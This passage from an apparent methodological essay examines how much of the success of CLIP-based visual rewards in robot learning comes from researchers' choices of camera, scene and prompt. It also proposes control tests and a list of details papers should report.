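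The strength of the evidence from the *Reward-Zero* ordering test depends heavily on the chance level used. The score rose throughout in two of six episodes. If all orders of the four frames were equally likely, a meaningless score would do at least that well only 2.3% of the time. But the correction that Zhang and colleagues apply favours the first step of each episode. If it always gives the first frame the lowest score, only the order of the other three can vary, and the probability rises to 26%. Under the same assumption, a meaningless score would get 12 of the 18 steps right on average, ignoring the small threshold for counting a step, compared with the actual result of 13. The goal sentence may still have contributed, but these results are weak evidence that it did.

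Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a trained robot's success. A meaningless reward might order four frames correctly, but a humanoid trained on it would be very unlikely to learn the splits. Choosing the best of several cameras can still exaggerate a real success rate. If ten cameras each lead to a policy with a true success rate of 50%, and each policy is tested in ten episodes, the highest measured success rate will be 74% on average.

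The remedy is to retest the winner. Jaswal and colleagues picked the best of 30 candidates based on three training runs each. They then trained the winner ten more times from scratch and reported the results of those runs instead of the original three.

### Replies to the criticism

Every robot needs its sensors aimed, so it may seem unfair to count a person's choice of view against CLIP. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), a robot learns to move its wrist camera until the target object is prominent near the top centre of the image. The researchers chose that position because the gripper fills the bottom half of the image and because an existing grasping policy worked best from there. Most people would still credit the policy, not the researchers, with the grasping.

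This is a fair reply about keeping the object in view. But while a poor view from the policy's camera makes the robot fail and keeps its score low, a poor view from the reward camera can let the score rise even as the robot fails. This happened in FetchReach, where the gripper lined up with its target in the camera's view without reaching it.

People need a clear view too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of simulated robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. On MetaWorld, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own scores. On Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch, the correlation was 0.36. The camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the person, and the raters were too generous, with an average of 0.45 against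 a true average of 0.24. (The 0.36 is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.76.)

Poor views also make judging harder for people, not just for CLIP. But people can decline to answer, and the raters marked 13 showings as impossible to judge, whereas CLIP always returns a cosine similarity. In the same project, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera hid the outcome. People then noticed the problem and rendered the clips again from better views.

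One camera placement may serve many tasks, which makes the effort per task small. Rocamonde and colleagues used one camera and one set of colours for all eight humanoid poses. They tuned the learning algorithm's settings on kneeling alone, and say that their listed prompts were the first ones they tried. The robot reached 100% success on four of the other seven poses. It is hard to attribute these results to fitting the view to each task, although the researchers knew all eight poses when they placed the camera.

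Writing a reward by hand also takes trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards for self-driving cars. All eight adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Placing one camera could easily be less work than that.

This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, at least in simulators. Language models can write reward code from a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward in the main experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Most searches there trained 40 policies, so the method takes a lot of computing power, but it saves much of the labour that a CLIP reward was supposed to save. On a real robot, where code can't directly look up an object's position, an image-based reward keeps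 more of its advantage.

Cui and colleagues and Mahmoudieh and colleagues described their arrangements openly, and Rocamonde and colleagues measured the effect of theirs, so it would be unfair to call their engineering "hidden". But someone who reads only a summary may think that the sentence alone produced the success.

In the kneeling experiments, textures and model size both mattered more than the camera change. This weakens the claim that favourable angles produced the success, but it only partly answers the broader criticism, because a person chose the textures too.

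Arranging the scene also has limits. The plain score failed on spatial relations even when the blocks were in view, and it still did poorly on tabletop tasks despite Wang and colleagues' clear views. If the choice of view accounted for most of the success, these arrangements should have worked better.

### Dividing the credit

The kneeling results allow a rough estimate of how much the view and the model each contributed. The largest model reached 100% in the rearranged scene and 36% in the original one. The next-largest model reached 0% in the rearranged scene. Nobody reported its result in the original scene, but it was probably also 0%.

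If the larger model is introduced first, it adds 36 points and the new scene adds 64. If the new scene is introduced first, it adds nothing and the larger model adds 100. The Shapley value divides credit by averaging over the two orders, which gives 68 points to the larger model and 32 to the scene, including both its textures and the camera. These figures cover only one pose and one pair of models, so they illustrate the method more than they establish how much credit each change deserves.

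For the camera alone, a useful measure is how much better the chosen view does than an average one from a set of sensible positions. The MVR experiments make this possible because they trained a humanoid with each of four cameras separately. The table shows how much the visual reward added to the return, compared with training on the hand-written reward alone:

| Task | Average camera | Best camera | Share of the best camera's gain that came from choosing it |
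|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 345 | 354 | 3% |
| Running | 28 | 227 | 88% |
| Walking over slopes | 111 | 143 | 22% |
| Sitting on a movable chair | 79 | 212 | 63% |

Almost any of the cameras worked well enough for standing, but most of the benefit for running depended on choosing the right one. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, since the best of four noisy results tends to be a lucky one. They also come from a video model used alongside a hand-written reward, so a plain CLIP reward could behave differently. Still, they suggest that the person's share of the success varies too much between tasks for a single figure to be useful.

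### Tests that would separate the explanations

Most of the useful tests need only recorded attempts, including failures, with the true reward known for each frame.

One test is to show people the exact image CLIP receives, cropped and shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and ask them how complete the task is. If they can't tell success from failure, the image probably lacks the information, and a better model may not help. If they can but CLIP can't, the weakness is in the model or the text prompt. The raters shouldn't be the people who designed the view, and they should be able to answer "can't tell".

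Researchers could also keep some cameras out of the design process. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) shows one way to do this, although it tests robot policies, not rewards. Its camera positions range from −90 to 90 degrees around the robot, in 5-degree steps. It trains on the 13 views spaced 15 degrees apart and tests on the remaining 24.

However, each of those test views is only 5 degrees from a training view. A stricter test would hold out a whole range, for example by choosing the design with cameras on the left and then training robots with cameras on the right. Tasks also need to be held out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tuned a method on four tasks and then checked that it kept its rank when those tasks were excluded.

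Someone could test whether a crop works because it shows the object by scoring the same crop with the object removed. In a simulator, they could delete the drawer and replay the arm's recorded movements. If the score still rises, the rise comes from the arm or the background. On real images, software would have to paint over the object, and any traces of the edit could affect the score.

Swapping the goal sentence tests whether the score depends on the text. As the drawer opens, the score for "the drawer is fully open" should rise and the score for "the drawer is fully closed" should fall. An unrelated sentence should show no consistent trend. If the correct sentence gains 0.006 and an unrelated one gains 0.005, only 0.001 of the rise is specific to the correct sentence. Zhou and colleagues compared images from five tasks with all five instructions. A reward also needs to distinguish stages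 of the same task, so comparing images from each stage with descriptions of every stage would be a closer test.

The last control replaces CLIP's image network with one that has the same structure but random weights. Its scores contain no learned information about drawers or language, but they still change with the picture. Whether a given change in the picture raises or lowers the score is arbitrary, so the test needs many random networks. The share of them that order the frames correctly is a realistic chance level for that recording, and could be far above 1/24.

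The same control would be useful in training. Adding a random network's score to Zhang and colleagues' hand-written reward would show whether the faster learning depended on CLIP at all.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a language model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from two other families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Someone who had tested only the first model, without the random control, would have given the correct rewards too much credit.

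### What a paper should report

Incomplete descriptions are common even for hand-written rewards. Of the ten papers on self-driving cars that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. For a CLIP reward, a reader also needs to know:

- the camera's position, direction and field of view, and whether it moves;
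- the image size before preprocessing, the method of resizing and the exact crop;
- the object's pixel share at the start and at success, and how many pixels change between them;
- the colours, textures and lighting, and anything made invisible;
- the CLIP model, the goal sentence and any correction to the score;
- how many views, crops, textures and wordings the researchers tried, including the ones they dropped;
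- what they used to choose between them, such as CLIP scores, labelled frames or success rates;
- which tasks and recordings they used for choosing, and which for the reported results;
- the result with the simulator's original view, or the average over several views;
- how they picked the final saved policy.

A few sample images at CLIP's input size would also help readers judge whether the task is visible.

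*From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) shows that camera details take little space to report. It places the cameras 2.65 metres from a simulated humanoid and 35 centimetres above its centre of mass, to keep the whole body in view and show its upper surface even when it lies on the floor. It also gives the image size, the lighting and the exact colours of the robot, the floor and a cube, with a warning that the scores depend on colours and textures.

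The cameras use the simulator's default 45-degree field of view, so at the robot's distance the picture covers about 2.2 metres from top to bottom. Each pixel then covers about one centimetre, and a hand 10 centimetres wide is smaller than one patch in any of the CLIP models compared earlier.
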